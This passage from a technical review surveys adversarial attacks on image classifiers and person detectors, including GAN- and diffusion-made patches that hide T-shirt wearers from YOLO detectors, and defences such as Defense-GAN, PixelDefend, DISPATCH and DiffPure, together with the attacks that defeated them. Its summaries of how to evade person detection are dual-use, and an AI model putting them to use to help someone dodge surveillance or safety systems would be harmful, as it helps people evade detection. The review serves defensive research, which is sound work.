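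### Did the generator help?

Casper and colleagues compared their full method with six reduced versions. They collected 250 disguised patches for each and tested every patch on 100 source images. The version that optimised pixels directly, with no generator and no disguise terms, was the least effective of the seven.

This seems odd, because a pixel search can in principle reach any picture that a generator can make, so the best pixel patch must be at least as effective as the best generated one. The likely explanation is that the pixel search got stuck and that the generator made good solutions easier to find.

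Real pictures of the target class, shrunk to patch size as controls, gave an average confidence in the target of only 0.24%, and crops from the centre of such pictures gave 0.18%. So the generated patches do more than show the target object in miniature. The comparison is a little uneven, because nobody searched the real pictures for the most effective ones.

For a physical test, Casper and colleagues made another 100 disguised patches, printed the ten that produced the highest confidence in the target class, and photographed each beside nine household objects, including a banana and a toaster. Over these 90 photographs, the ResNet50's average confidence in the target class was 31.2%, more than half the patches' digital effect. The standard deviation was 31.8 percentage points, so some pairs of patch and object worked far better than others. Because only the best tenth of the patches were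 printed, these figures don't show how well a typical patch works.

Patches made without access to the ResNet50 did worse. Casper and colleagues optimised 64 square and 64 generalized patches against seven other networks. Many failed on the ResNet50, though a sizeable fraction raised its average confidence in the target class above 10%.

### Copying and pasting real objects

A generated patch might fool a classifier because of a faint pattern that BigGAN leaves in its pictures, or because of a visible feature, such as a shape or colour, that the classifier associates with the target class. Casper and colleagues devised a test of whether the visible feature can cause the error without the generator.

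1. Generate patches that turn one class into another, for example bees into flies, this time without the disguise terms.
2. Look through the patches for a recurring motif that resembles a real object. The bee-to-fly patches contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light.
3. Paste an unaltered photograph of that object into real photographs of the first class.
4. See whether the classifier makes the predicted error.

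Pasting a traffic light into one photograph changed the ResNet50's label from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97% confidence. Adding a blue object likewise moved its classification of Indian elephants towards "African elephant".

The pasted object was chosen based on the generated patches but never passed through BigGAN, so flaws in the generator can't have caused these errors. This is good evidence that some of the patches exploit associations the classifier learned. But a generated patch could also contain a hidden pattern, so the visible motif may not account for its whole effect.

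The size of the effect is much less certain. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept. They present the six images out of 50 in which each insertion most raised the classifier's confidence in the target class, and they tried up to ten natural objects for most of the attacks. Bees and flies are also easy to confuse. Pasting in an object covers part of the photograph and creates hard edges, so a comparison with random objects of the same size would show how much the traffic light itself matters.

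The copy/paste results are consistent with the control in which real target-class pictures had almost no effect, because the two tested different things. The control tested whether a small picture could move any photograph towards the picture's own class. The copy/paste test starts from one class that is already close to the target, so it needs only a feature that changes the classifier's answer from one to the other. The features also depended on the starting class, since patches for turning traffic lights into flies looked different from those for turning bees into flies. Pictures optimised only to look as much like "fly" as possible to the classifier contained little that suggested a traffic light.

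The same approach can expose associations that are objectionable in themselves. For example, patches for "bikini" contained a particular type of skin. Other associations were reasonable, such as the stripes of a barber's pole in patches for "barbershop".

### Hiding people from a detector

Most later work on generated patches concerns object detectors. A detector draws boxes on an image and estimates, for each box, the probability that it contains an object and the probability of each class. A patch meant to hide people has to lower the product of the "object" and "person" probabilities. The true label is clear in these experiments, because the image still shows a person even if the patch they wear looks like a dog.

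Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, searched the latent codes of BigGAN and StyleGAN2. They pasted each generated image onto the clothing of people in photographs and changed the code to lower the detector's score. They limited each number in the code to try to keep the picture realistic. But their default limit allowed values far beyond any the generator would have been trained on, so it did not alone keep the search among typical codes.

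Two methods replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) started from a picture that Stable Diffusion had made from a text prompt. In each round, they added noise to the picture, removed the noise under the same prompt, and used the detector's gradient to update the original picture. In *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on cats and searched its starting noise, penalizing noise whose mean and variance strayed from those of a standard normal distribution.

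All three reported average precision, which combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. They counted the detector's own boxes on unpatched photographs as correct, so the score without a patch is 100%. The table gives results for YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, on the INRIA pedestrian photographs.

| What covers part of each person | Average precision | Reported by |
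|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 75.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| Grey square | 64.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| Generated picture, no search | 63.8% | Lin and colleagues |
| Cat, from a diffusion model | 15.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Dog, from a GAN | 8.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| Dog, from a diffusion model | 8.5% | Lin and colleagues |
| Patch optimised pixel by pixel | 3.3% | Hu and colleagues |

Even a grey square lowers the score by 35 points, so much of the damage comes from covering part of the body. The generated picture made without a search lowered the score no more than the grey square did. This hints that effective patches are uncommon among a generator's ordinary outputs, although one picture cannot establish a rate. The searched patches are therefore good evidence that a generator can produce effective patches, but no evidence that ordinary sampling has an appreciable chance of producing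 one.

The pixel-optimised patch was the most effective, even though Thys and colleagues had made it for a different detector, YOLOv2. The three animal patches in the table were made against YOLOv4-tiny itself.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that the detector could label their printed patch as a cat while missing the person holding it. They contrast this with GAN patches that people, but not detectors, recognised as a Pomeranian. At least in their test, the detector did not have to misclassify the patch to miss the person.

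### How natural do the patches look?

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys, each asking 24 people to vote on whether pictures looked natural. In the published examples from the first survey, 66.7% and 75.0% of participants voted that two GAN patches looked natural, compared with 8.3% and 50.0% for two earlier pixel-optimised patches. In the second survey, 62.5% voted that a GAN patch looked natural, compared with 100% for a real photograph of a dog.

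Lin and colleagues surveyed 114 people and got a very different result for the GAN method. Only 14.0% called Hu and colleagues' GAN patch natural, compared with 69.3% for Lin and colleagues' diffusion patch, 2.6% for the patch by Thys and colleagues, and almost everyone for a real photograph. The three patch percentages correspond to whole numbers of votes out of 114 (16, 79 and 3), which suggests that each describes a single picture.

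The GAN method's score may have fallen from around 70% to 14% because the two surveys used different patches, or because the newer pictures beside them made the GAN patch look worse. Lin and colleagues also first showed their participants examples of what they meant by a natural patch. Ratings from different surveys therefore cannot be compared directly. When Lin and colleagues showed participants pairs of patches made against the same detector, 64% to 93% preferred the diffusion patch, depending on the detector.

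Chen and colleagues had two groups of 30 people rate how natural their patches looked on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 87.3. The diffusion dog's 69.3% is a share of votes, so the two figures don't show that the cats in Chen's patches look more natural than the dog.

None of the three studies used the kind of equivalence test that SCOOTER requires, and the real photographs did better in the votes that included them. People also rated the patches as separate pictures and were not asked whether a person wearing one looked ordinary.

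### Does looking natural make a patch weaker?

Hu and colleagues argue that making a patch look more natural inevitably makes it somewhat less effective, because detectors learn from large collections of photographs to ignore most distortions that occur naturally. To measure this, they made five patches with different limits on the latent code and asked ten people to rank how natural they looked. The patches ranked as less natural were better at hiding people from detectors.

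There must be a trade-off in a weak sense, because requiring a patch to look natural only removes options, so it can't make the best available patch more effective and may make it less so. How much effectiveness is lost depends on the generator. The diffusion dog by Lin and colleagues was as effective against YOLOv4-tiny as the GAN dog and looked more natural to their participants. When they dropped the text prompt after the first picture, the patch lost its natural appearance but became only slightly more effective, lowering the detector's average precision from 8.5% to 8.2%.

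The loss is clearer across many detectors. Lin and colleagues optimised one patch against nine detectors at once and reached an average of 32.4%. The pixel-optimised patch, made against one of the nine, reached 19.9%.

A generator may also be unable to produce a patch that still fools a detector when the patch is distorted. Hu and colleagues trained one patch with every distortion they could simulate, including rotation, creases, blur and partial covering. They then tested it under the same distortions. The detector's average precision was 60.4%, only slightly lower, and so only slightly better for the attacker, than the 63.4% they got with a patch trained without distortions. They suspect that the GAN's latent space is too limited to contain a patch that withstands all of them.

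Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) measured the trade-off differently in *BadPatch*. They began with a reference picture, worked out the partly noised version from which Stable Diffusion would recreate it, and changed that version within a set limit. A second round of changes raised the attack's success rate by 1.2 to 4.3 percentage points on four detectors, but lowered the similarity between the patch and a written description of the reference picture by 5.0 to 13.2 points. CLIP calculated the similarity, so these figures measure how far the patch drifted from its subject, not whether people found it natural.

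### Newer detectors

Wang and colleagues included several newer detectors, such as YOLOv12 (2025) and the transformer-based RT-DETR. They also tested the unmodified reference picture, the most useful control in these experiments. The table gives attack success rates, so higher figures mean worse detection. The last two columns compare a natural-looking patch with T-SEA, a pixel-optimised patch. Both were made against YOLOv4-tiny and then applied to other detectors.

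| Detector | Grey patch | Unaltered picture | BadPatch, made for this detector | BadPatch, made for YOLOv4-tiny | T-SEA, made for YOLOv4-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 15.5% | 35.0% | 69.9% | 50.3% | 49.3% |
| YOLOv10s | 13.2% | 16.0% | 66.1% | 27.8% | 61.1% |
| YOLOv12s | 12.3% | 17.4% | 63.7% | 21.0% | 62.1% |
| RT-DETR | 16.5% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 46.5% | 32.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.3% | 23.3% | 38.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |

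Newer detectors are still vulnerable to a patch made for them. Faster R-CNN, the oldest in the table, was the hardest to fool with such a patch. How well a natural-looking patch transfers depends heavily on the detector. On YOLOv10s and YOLOv12s, a natural-looking patch made for another detector did only slightly better than the unaltered picture, while T-SEA stayed above 60%. On RT-DETR, the natural-looking patch transferred better than T-SEA.

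The unaltered picture was more than twice as damaging to YOLOv5s as a grey patch. Without any adversarial search, it achieved half of BadPatch's success on that detector, 35.0 of 69.9 points. On YOLOv10s and YOLOv12s, the search contributed most of the effect. This control qualifies the earlier hint that a picture made without a search does no more damage than a blank square, at least for some detectors. It tested only one picture, which the experimenters selected.

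### On real T-shirts

Unlike a wholly generated image, a photograph of someone wearing a printed patch was taken by a camera, and photographs of people in T-shirts with dogs on them are an ordinary part of the data manifold. These tests therefore come closer to satisfying the third meaning of "contain" than most searches for whole images do. The argument is weaker for a shirt covered in a strange pattern, because such shirts hardly ever appear in ordinary photographs, which is why it matters that the patch looks natural.

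Hu and colleagues filmed two people side by side, one in the adversarial shirt and the other in an ordinary one. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt. It detected the person in the adversarial shirt in 24% of cases in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway, and 43% to 44% outdoors. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) adds a test in which the wearer turned. Outdoors, the detection rate rose from 50.5% when the wearer faced the camera to 82.4% when the wearer turned.

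Lin and colleagues also printed their patches on shirts and reported that the detector's average precision was 23.3% indoors and 22.7% outdoors. Chen and colleagues had people hold a printed patch in front of themselves indoors, which hid them from YOLOv3 with a 75% success rate. Wang and colleagues photographed 20 volunteers wearing nine shirt designs in places like a cafeteria and a subway station, and published the 1,131 pictures so that others could test defences.

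The physical comparisons did not include a shirt printed with an ordinary picture of a dog. An unaltered picture substantially affected some detectors when pasted in digitally, so part of the effect in these videos may come from wearing any large printed picture.

### Removing a patch by redrawing it

A defence can also try to find and remove the patch before the detector runs, which is harder when the patch looks natural. Lin and colleagues tested Segment and Complete, a defence that learned to recognise noise-like patches. It raised YOLOv2's average precision from 2.7% to 24.5% against the pixel-optimised patch and from 12.1% to 16.3% against the GAN patch. The score stayed at 11.6% against the diffusion patch.

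*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that needs no information about what patches look like. It redraws the whole image and keeps the new version only where it differs most from the original.

1. Cover half of the image with a checkerboard mask, and have a diffusion model fill in the covered squares from the uncovered ones.
2. Do the same with the opposite squares, and combine the two results into a completely redrawn image.
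3. Measure how much each pixel changed, smooth the result, and divide the pixels into a group with large changes and a group with small ones.
4. Replace the pixels in the first group with their redrawn versions, and leave the others alone.

The diffusion model is meant to reproduce ordinary content fairly closely but replace an adversarial pattern with something more typical. The table shows average precision against human annotations, so even the scores without a patch are below 100%. The GAN patches come from Hu and colleagues' method.

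| Detector | No patch | Pixel-optimised patch | The same, repaired | GAN patch | The same, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.0% | 49.8% | 90.3% | 70.7% | 84.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.3% | 51.0% | 93.2% | 71.3% | 90.6% |
| DETR | 94.5% | 65.6% | 93.2% | 87.7% | 92.5% |

The natural-looking patches initially did less harm, but more of that harm remained after the repair. A plausible reason is that half of the dog is still visible whenever the diffusion model redraws the other half, so the model draws a similar dog. Applying the repair to images that had no patch raised overall average precision from 93.9% to 95.1% and took about a third of a second per image.

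Ma and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the defence. They added a term to the search that favours patches the diffusion model changes little when it redraws them, so the patch had to be both adversarial and close to what the diffusion model would generate. The two aims conflicted. Giving the new term more weight weakened the attack, and YOLOv3's score without any defence rose from 70.7% to 82.6% for the GAN patch and from 49.8% to 85.7% for the pixel-optimised one. With the defence, the score stayed at 84% or higher for both. During a search for a pixel-optimised patch, a step that helped one aim nearly always hurt the other.

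This is the most direct measurement of the trade-off, because it judges naturalness by a learned manifold instead of human opinion. The search found no patches that were both strong and stable under redrawing, but a better search might. The patches by Lin and colleagues are a reason for caution, since they come from a diffusion model and are still highly effective. Ma and colleagues did not test such patches. Their test with printed patches, in which the attack's success against YOLOv3 indoors fell from 99% to 20%, used only pixel-optimised ones.

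## Can the learned manifold protect a classifier?

A learned manifold can offer a classifier some protection, but much less than the first defences seemed to provide. Those defences replaced each input with a nearby image from a generative model before classifying it, and they lost most of their protective effect when attackers searched for misclassified images that the generator can produce. Defences built on diffusion models hold up better, although later tests found about a third less accuracy than first reported. Training a classifier on images found by searching the generator's latent space makes it better at labelling such images, but experiments so far have not shown that this training eliminates the images that fool it.

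### The defence that ought to work

Suppose a classifier correctly labels every image a generator can produce. An attacker may alter a photograph in any way, but the defender replaces the altered picture with the nearest image the generator can produce before classifying it. The classifier then receives only images it labels correctly, so the defence can fail only if the nearest image shows something different from the original photograph.

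In the two-pixel example, an attacker fools the classifier sign(x₁ + 10·x₂) by moving the real picture (0.5, 0) to (0.5, −0.06). Replacing the altered picture with the nearest point on the line of real pictures gives (0.5, 0), which undoes the attack.

Projection does not help the classifier sign(x₁ − 0.2), whose errors lie on the line. An attacker can move (0.25, 0) to (0.15, 0), which is still a positive picture on the line, but the classifier labels it negative. Projection can also cause errors if the generator is faulty. The curve (z, −0.06·z²) misses the unaltered real picture (2, 0), so projection moves the picture to the nearest point on the curve, roughly (1.95, −0.23). The first classifier mislabels that point, although it labelled the original correctly.

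The defence therefore depends on the first meaning of "contain", since a single misclassified image close to the original is enough to defeat it.

### Defense-GAN and PixelDefend

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, put this idea into practice with a GAN trained on unaltered images. For an input x, the defence looks for the code

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives G(z*) to the classifier. No formula gives this minimum, so the program takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random codes and keeps the best result.

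Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers of handwritten digits against an attacker who knew every detail of the classifier and the defence. Under the strongest of three attacks, the undefended classifiers correctly classified 3% to 14% of digits, and the defended ones 92% to 99%. They also proposed using the distance between x and G(z*) to detect attacks, since an altered image should lie further from the generator's range than an unaltered one. They warned that a badly trained GAN would weaken the defence on both altered and unaltered images.

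*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used PixelCNN, a model that predicts the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. PixelCNN has no latent code and gives every possible image a nonzero probability, so "manifold" here can only mean the region where the probability is high.

PixelCNN typically assigned adversarially altered CIFAR-10 photographs probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those of real ones, which fits the view that adversarial images lie off the learned manifold. But random noise also made the photographs improbable, and it fooled the classifier far less often. Low probability alone therefore does not explain why adversarial images fool classifiers.

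Their defence, PixelDefend, looks for the most probable image X* near the input X:

maximise p(X*), with no pixel value of X* more than ε from its value in X

Finding the exact answer would take far too long, so the program goes through the pixel values in order and sets each to the most probable value within the allowed range. Under the strongest attack tested, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 84% on small pictures of clothing.

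### Hidden gradients

Both defences are hard to attack because most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss back to the pixels, and here it must pass through hundreds of descent steps or thousands of runs of PixelCNN. Samangouei and colleagues listed this difficulty as an advantage.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that spoiling the gradient is a reason to doubt a defence, because it stops the attacker's search from finding adversarial images that may still exist. They pointed to a suspicious result for Defense-GAN, in which an attack with no limit on how far it could change a digit still failed at least 70% of the time. Such an attack should always succeed, because it could replace the digit with a different one, so its failure meant that the search was getting stuck.

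The effect of the number of descent steps also suggests that closeness to the manifold is not what protects the classifier. If it were, more steps should have helped in both of the following tests, because they make the projection more exact. When an attacker followed the gradient through the defence, one digit classifier's accuracy did rise, from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. But when the attacker instead built the images on a substitute network, accuracy eventually fell as the number of steps grew. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the fall to long descents reproducing some of the adversarial pattern.

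To get around the spoiled gradient, Athalye and colleagues used the fact that a purifier g returns an image close to its input. They ran the purifier normally when computing the classifier's answer, but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

The approximation is crude, but its errors tend to average out over many steps. Attacks using it cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with PixelDefend to 9%, compared with 46% in the original evaluation. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra protection.

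### Misclassified images in the generator's own range

For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues also tested the idea itself. They assumed that the defender could find the nearest image in the range perfectly, and asked whether that would be safe. Their search started at the code nearest to a real digit x and changed the code to minimise

‖G(z) − x‖² + c·ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer and c sets how much that counts. Every result is an image that the generator can make, so a perfect projection would return it unchanged.

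The search succeeded for every digit. Confined to the generator's range, the attacker needed an average change with a Euclidean length of about 2.1, only about one and a half times the 1.45 needed to attack the undefended classifier when any pixel could be altered. Among the searches of learned generators, this is one of the clearest demonstrations that images that fool a classifier exist within the generator's range, because each image lies close to a real digit whose label is known. The search doesn't measure how often random codes produce such images.

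The real Defense-GAN resisted these images because its descent steps did not find the nearest point exactly and moved them elsewhere in the generator's range. The imprecise projection thus protected the classifier from errors on the learned manifold. Athalye and colleagues used the gradient approximation against the real defence and reduced accuracy only to 55%.

An attacker who makes images from scratch can avoid even this difficulty. *Generative Models for Security* (2021), a survey, notes that such images may defeat Defense-GAN because they contain no explicit perturbation to remove. The distance alarm would not help either, because an image made with the defender's own generator is at distance zero from that generator's range.

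### Pairs of nearby images with different answers

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, looked for two codes at once. Let C be the classifier and L a measure of how much two of its answers differ. The search is

maximise L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) over z and z′, with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

The limit comes from adding three distances. A real image x lies within η of its replacement in the range, the attacker moves x by at most ε, and the altered image lies within η of its own replacement, so the two replacements are at most 2η + ε apart. If the classifier gives the same answer for any two images in the range that are this close, no attack of size ε can change the defended classifier's answer, even if the projection is inexact.

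This search addresses the title question more directly than most, because both images belong to the learned manifold and neither has to resemble a training image. It also partly avoids the need to know the true label. If two images are so alike that they must show the same thing, but the classifier labels them differently, at least one label is wrong.

The argument fails when the pair lies on the true boundary between two classes. Jalal and colleagues saw signs of this with a classifier that labelled faces male or female. The paired images tended to have features of both classes, and the small differences between them were often meaningful, such as a trace of facial hair.

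Training cannot remove every such pair if the latent space is connected and the generator continuous, because a path of codes then leads from any face labelled "male" to any face labelled "female", and somewhere on it the label changes between two almost identical images. A classifier can only make the change gradual, by having low confidence near the boundary. That is roughly what happened when Jalal and colleagues trained the face classifier against the search. Before this training, 57% of the pairs close enough to count received different labels. Afterwards, the search still found different labels for 22% of pairs, but the two answers differed very little in confidence.

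### Defense-GAN at 3%

An attack on Defense-GAN itself had to start from a given test digit, so Jalal and colleagues fixed one image of the pair and searched for the other. They also added random noise to the generated image at every step and maximised the average loss. This made the result robust to Defense-GAN's projection, which recovers a code near the attacker's rather than the exact one.

Accuracy fell to 3% with the defence settings that Athalye and colleagues used and to 5% with the original settings. The 3% result means that for 97% of the 10,000 test digits, the generator could produce a nearby image that still fooled the classifier after the defence had processed it.

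The limit on the change is loose for images described as "nearby". It corresponds to a Euclidean length of 4.0, or about 14% of each pixel's range if spread evenly. A change of that size can close a gap or lengthen a stroke in a generated digit, but Jalal and colleagues took the original digit's label as the true one. Some of their successes may therefore have changed the digit itself rather than fooled the classifier. This objection applies less to the earlier search, whose changes had an average length of 2.1.

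### A classifier trained against the pairs

Jalal and colleagues then used the pair search to train a better digit classifier. They started with a network that had already had ordinary adversarial training and repeated two steps about ten times. First, they found 50 pairs in the range of a VAE and updated the network once to bring its outputs on each pair closer together. Then they ran five more passes of adversarial training over the training set. The table gives accuracy on real test digits when an attacker may change the pixels by up to the stated Euclidean distance. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

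| Training | Length 1.5 | Length 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| Adversarial training with the pair search | 96.26% | 95.21% |

The gain at length 1.5 is large for so few extra training images. The last column is harder to believe. All three networks were trained against changes of length 1.5. When the limit rose to 2.5, two of them lost 14 and 22 points, but the third lost only one. According to Athalye and colleagues, one sign of a spoiled gradient is that an attack's success rate hardly rises with the size of the change. All the attacks in this test followed gradients to the pixels, so the third network may be less robust than the table suggests.

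Jalal and colleagues also argued that a classifier with no conflicting pairs on the manifold would have no adversarial examples near real images. This is true if the defender first projects each input onto the manifold, but not for the classifier by itself, and sign(x₁ + 10·x₂) is a counterexample. Training only on the manifold doesn't fix errors just off it, which may be why the two kinds of training worked well together.

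The pairs had to be used sparingly, because with too many, the network adapted to artefacts of the generator and could end up classifying real digits no better than chance.

### Is the idea wrong, or only the manifold?

A defender can reply that these attacks exploit badly learned manifolds, and that projection onto a good one would work. The curve images of Kindermans and Staats, whose manifold is known exactly, partly support this. Their pixel attack moved an image 0.15 from the original, which is itself a real curve, so a perfect projection would return a curve at most 0.15 from the altered image and at most 0.30 from the original. The attacker would then have to find a misclassified real curve within that distance of the original, and the search along the manifold found far fewer errors than the pixel attack did.

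Nobody has an exact manifold of photographs to project onto. Some faults in a learned manifold will also persist however long the generator trains. Jang and colleagues proved, for example, that a generator with too few separate clouds of codes must produce images that fall between classes. Even an exact manifold would not protect a classifier from mistakes on real data. Projecting onto the spheres that Gilmer and colleagues used, for example, would not remove their classifier's errors, because those errors already lie on the spheres.

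### Add noise, denoise, classify

Diffusion models learn the distribution of photographs far better than the GANs of 2018 did, and DiffPure, a simple method from 2022, uses one to purify a classifier's input. The defender adds enough noise to hide a faint adversarial pattern but not the subject of the picture. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result.

The denoising takes many steps, and both the added noise and the standard sampler are random. An attacker must therefore differentiate through a long computation, and the defence changes with every use. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that defences with injected noise often get most of their robustness from spoiling the gradients an attacker uses. They add that a defence can have this weakness without showing any of the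 usual warning signs.

Estimates of DiffPure's accuracy have fallen accordingly. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) collects the published figures for CIFAR-10 and adds new ones.

| Test of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, with estimated gradients | 70.64% |
| First re-evaluation, with full gradients averaged over the randomness | 46.84% |
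| Second re-evaluation | 45.83% |
| Separate test with the randomness controlled | 16.8% |
| Liu and Wei, fresh random draws, ordinary attack | 71.9% |
| Liu and Wei, fresh random draws, averaged attack | 59.3% |
| Liu and Wei, attacker knows the random draws | 23.7% |

The last three rows are for the same purifier, which left the classifier about 86% accurate on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, with a tighter limit on pixel changes, accuracy was 59.0% under an averaged attack and 29.5% when the attacker knew the draws.

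Which figure is right depends on the attacker. Liu and Wei count only the lowest as genuine robustness, because it comes from an attack on the exact function that classifies the image. An attacker can't target that function if the defender draws new noise for each picture and keeps it secret. In that case about 46% is the best-supported figure, since two separate re-evaluations reached it. A better way of averaging over the noise could lower it by bringing the attack closer to the ideal one. An attacker who can submit the same picture many times also needs only one draw that fools the classifier.

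By comparison, Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in 2018. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that diffusion purification did not clearly outperform the older method.

### What purification does to an image

Liu and Wei found that purification moved altered pictures further from the originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it brings them back towards the originals. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the originals was 1.08 after the attack and 3.64 after purification. A visual similarity score also fell.

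Most of this movement comes from chance. Liu and Wei estimated that the random draws affect the output about 170 times as much as slight alterations to a picture do. An attack designed for one set of draws is therefore poorly suited to another. Two attacks on the same picture, designed for different sets, had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over many draws raised the correlation with the ideal attack only to 0.17. When Liu and Wei deliberately designed attacks for one set of draws and tested them with another, accuracy was 77.4%, similar to the early optimistic figures.

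With the draws held fixed, purification does something more useful. It maps a small neighbourhood of pictures to a smaller one, and a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 shrank to 0.24. The compression rate is

‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where g is the purifier with its random draws fixed and η a small change to the picture. At a rate of 0.231, the classifier receives a change less than a quarter as large as the one the attacker made. From this rate and the classifier's own sensitivity, Liu and Wei predicted an accuracy of 26.0% and measured 23.7%. Adding more noise before denoising increased the compression, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% at the lowest noise level to 35.3% at the highest. Too much noise destroys the picture, however, and then the classifier makes more errors on unaltered photographs too.

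### Which changes survive

Compression is not the same in every direction. Liu and Wei work this out for data that follow a normal distribution with variance σ² in a given direction. A purifier that moves each picture a small step h towards higher probability multiplies any change in that direction by

1 − h/σ²

Real images vary a lot along the data manifold and hardly at all away from it. With h = 0.01, each step multiplies a change along a direction of variance 1 by 0.99, and a change along a direction of variance 0.02 by 0.5. After ten steps, 90% of the first change remains and 0.1% of the second.

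Diffusion models are more complicated, but Liu and Wei measured a similar pattern of compression during denoising. The compression was strong at first and weakened as the off-manifold part of the change disappeared. They conclude that purification removes changes off the manifold and largely preserves changes along it.

This is the most important result about purification for the question here, because it explains why the method helps against pixel attacks, which mostly push images off the manifold. It also implies that an image found by latent search should pass through nearly intact, since the diffusion model would treat it like any other picture. This prediction fits the earlier finding that repairing patched photographs left more of the harm when the patch looked natural. But Liu and Wei attacked pixels, so they did not measure how well purification handles images from a latent search.

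### Does training on the images remove them?

If purification cannot remove errors on the learned manifold, the classifier itself has to stop making them. Stutz and colleagues found that training on on-manifold errors improved accuracy on ordinary images when they knew the exact manifold of their letter images, but did so less reliably when they had to learn the manifold.

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran the most complete test with photographs, extending their earlier work on StyleGAN. They searched for new adversarial images throughout training, changed different layers of the generator in turn, and discarded any image that took more than ten steps to fool the classifier, since those tended to look unrealistic. Half of the training images were adversarial and half ordinary. The table gives results for photographs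 of ten kinds of scene.

| Training | Unaltered photographs | Latent search | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 0.0% | – |
| On images from latent search | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% |
| On pixel attacks | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% |
| On pixel attacks, with clean and attacked images normalised separately | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6% |

Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose slightly, as did accuracy on faces, from 95.7% to 96.2%, and on CIFAR-10, from 96.1% to 96.5%. These gains are small, but training on pixel attacks usually lowers accuracy. Robustness to latent search improved most, while the networks trained on pixel attacks had almost none. Those networks did better against pixel attacks, although the network trained on latent search still resisted them far better than an ordinary network would be expected to.

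Poursaeed and colleagues do not make clear whether the 78.4% comes from a new search after training or from images found against the original network. Reused images would be a weak test, since a different network labels many such images correctly without any special training. The very low scores of the other trained networks suggest a new search for each one. Even then, the search probably had a step limit, because searching until the classifier made a mistake would give a score of 0% for almost any network.

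With a poorer generator, the training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Poursaeed and colleagues repeated it with images from the older GAN search by Song, Kushman and colleagues. Accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 85%, but accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 99.5% to 98.2% for handwritten digits, from 97.8% to 96.4% for house numbers and from 98.0% to 96.9% for faces. They blame the quality of the images, which the search also required to keep the label given by an auxiliary classifier. Xiao and colleagues had earlier found that a single method produced a gain on ImageNet and a large loss on CIFAR-10.

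### A manifold of features

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, use the manifold differently, and study datasets in which some classes have a hundred times as many examples as others. They make training images with ordinary pixel attacks, but penalize attacks that move an image away from its class, as measured by its features, the numbers a classifier computes just before choosing a label. A small generator for each class produces typical features, and the penalty is the distance from the image's features to the nearest ones the generator can produce.

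On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the penalty alone raised accuracy under a strong set of pixel attacks from 25.9% to 27.6%. For the rarest classes, it rose from 12.1% to 15.8%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs hardly changed, from 56.1% to 56.3%. The full method reached 34.6% under attack and 62.3% on unaltered photographs, but it also spreads the classes evenly in feature space, so the manifold penalty accounts for only part of the gain.

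The penalty probably does not involve a manifold. In the training objective as Xian and colleagues write it, each generator minimises the average squared distance between its output for a random code and the features of a randomly chosen image. Since the code and the image are unrelated, the generator does best by ignoring the code and always producing the average features of the class. The "manifold" then shrinks to a point, and the penalty keeps attacked images near the centre of their class. That could well be useful, but it would not show that training on a learned image manifold works. The evaluation used pixel attacks and did not include a latent search.

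### Another generator

A network trained on StyleGAN's images might learn to handle StyleGAN's faults instead of correcting its own mistakes about scenes. This worry is realistic because detectors can tell such generators' images from real photographs almost perfectly, and Jalal and colleagues saw a digit classifier adapt to its generator's artefacts.

Some of Poursaeed and colleagues' results suggest that their network learned more than that. It correctly classified 52.3% of photographs under a recolouring attack and 47.8% under an attack that bends the image slightly, although it had trained against neither. In a separate test, the accuracy of a network that distinguished cats from cars rose from 91.4% to 92.0% on photographs from ImageNet, which it had not trained on. But recolouring and bending alter real photographs, whereas another generator would have its own set of images and its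 own weak spots. None of the three groups used a second generator to search for errors in its retrained classifier, so it is unknown whether the training removed errors in general or only those the first generator could reach.

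## What happens when a generator is optimised to please a learned judge?

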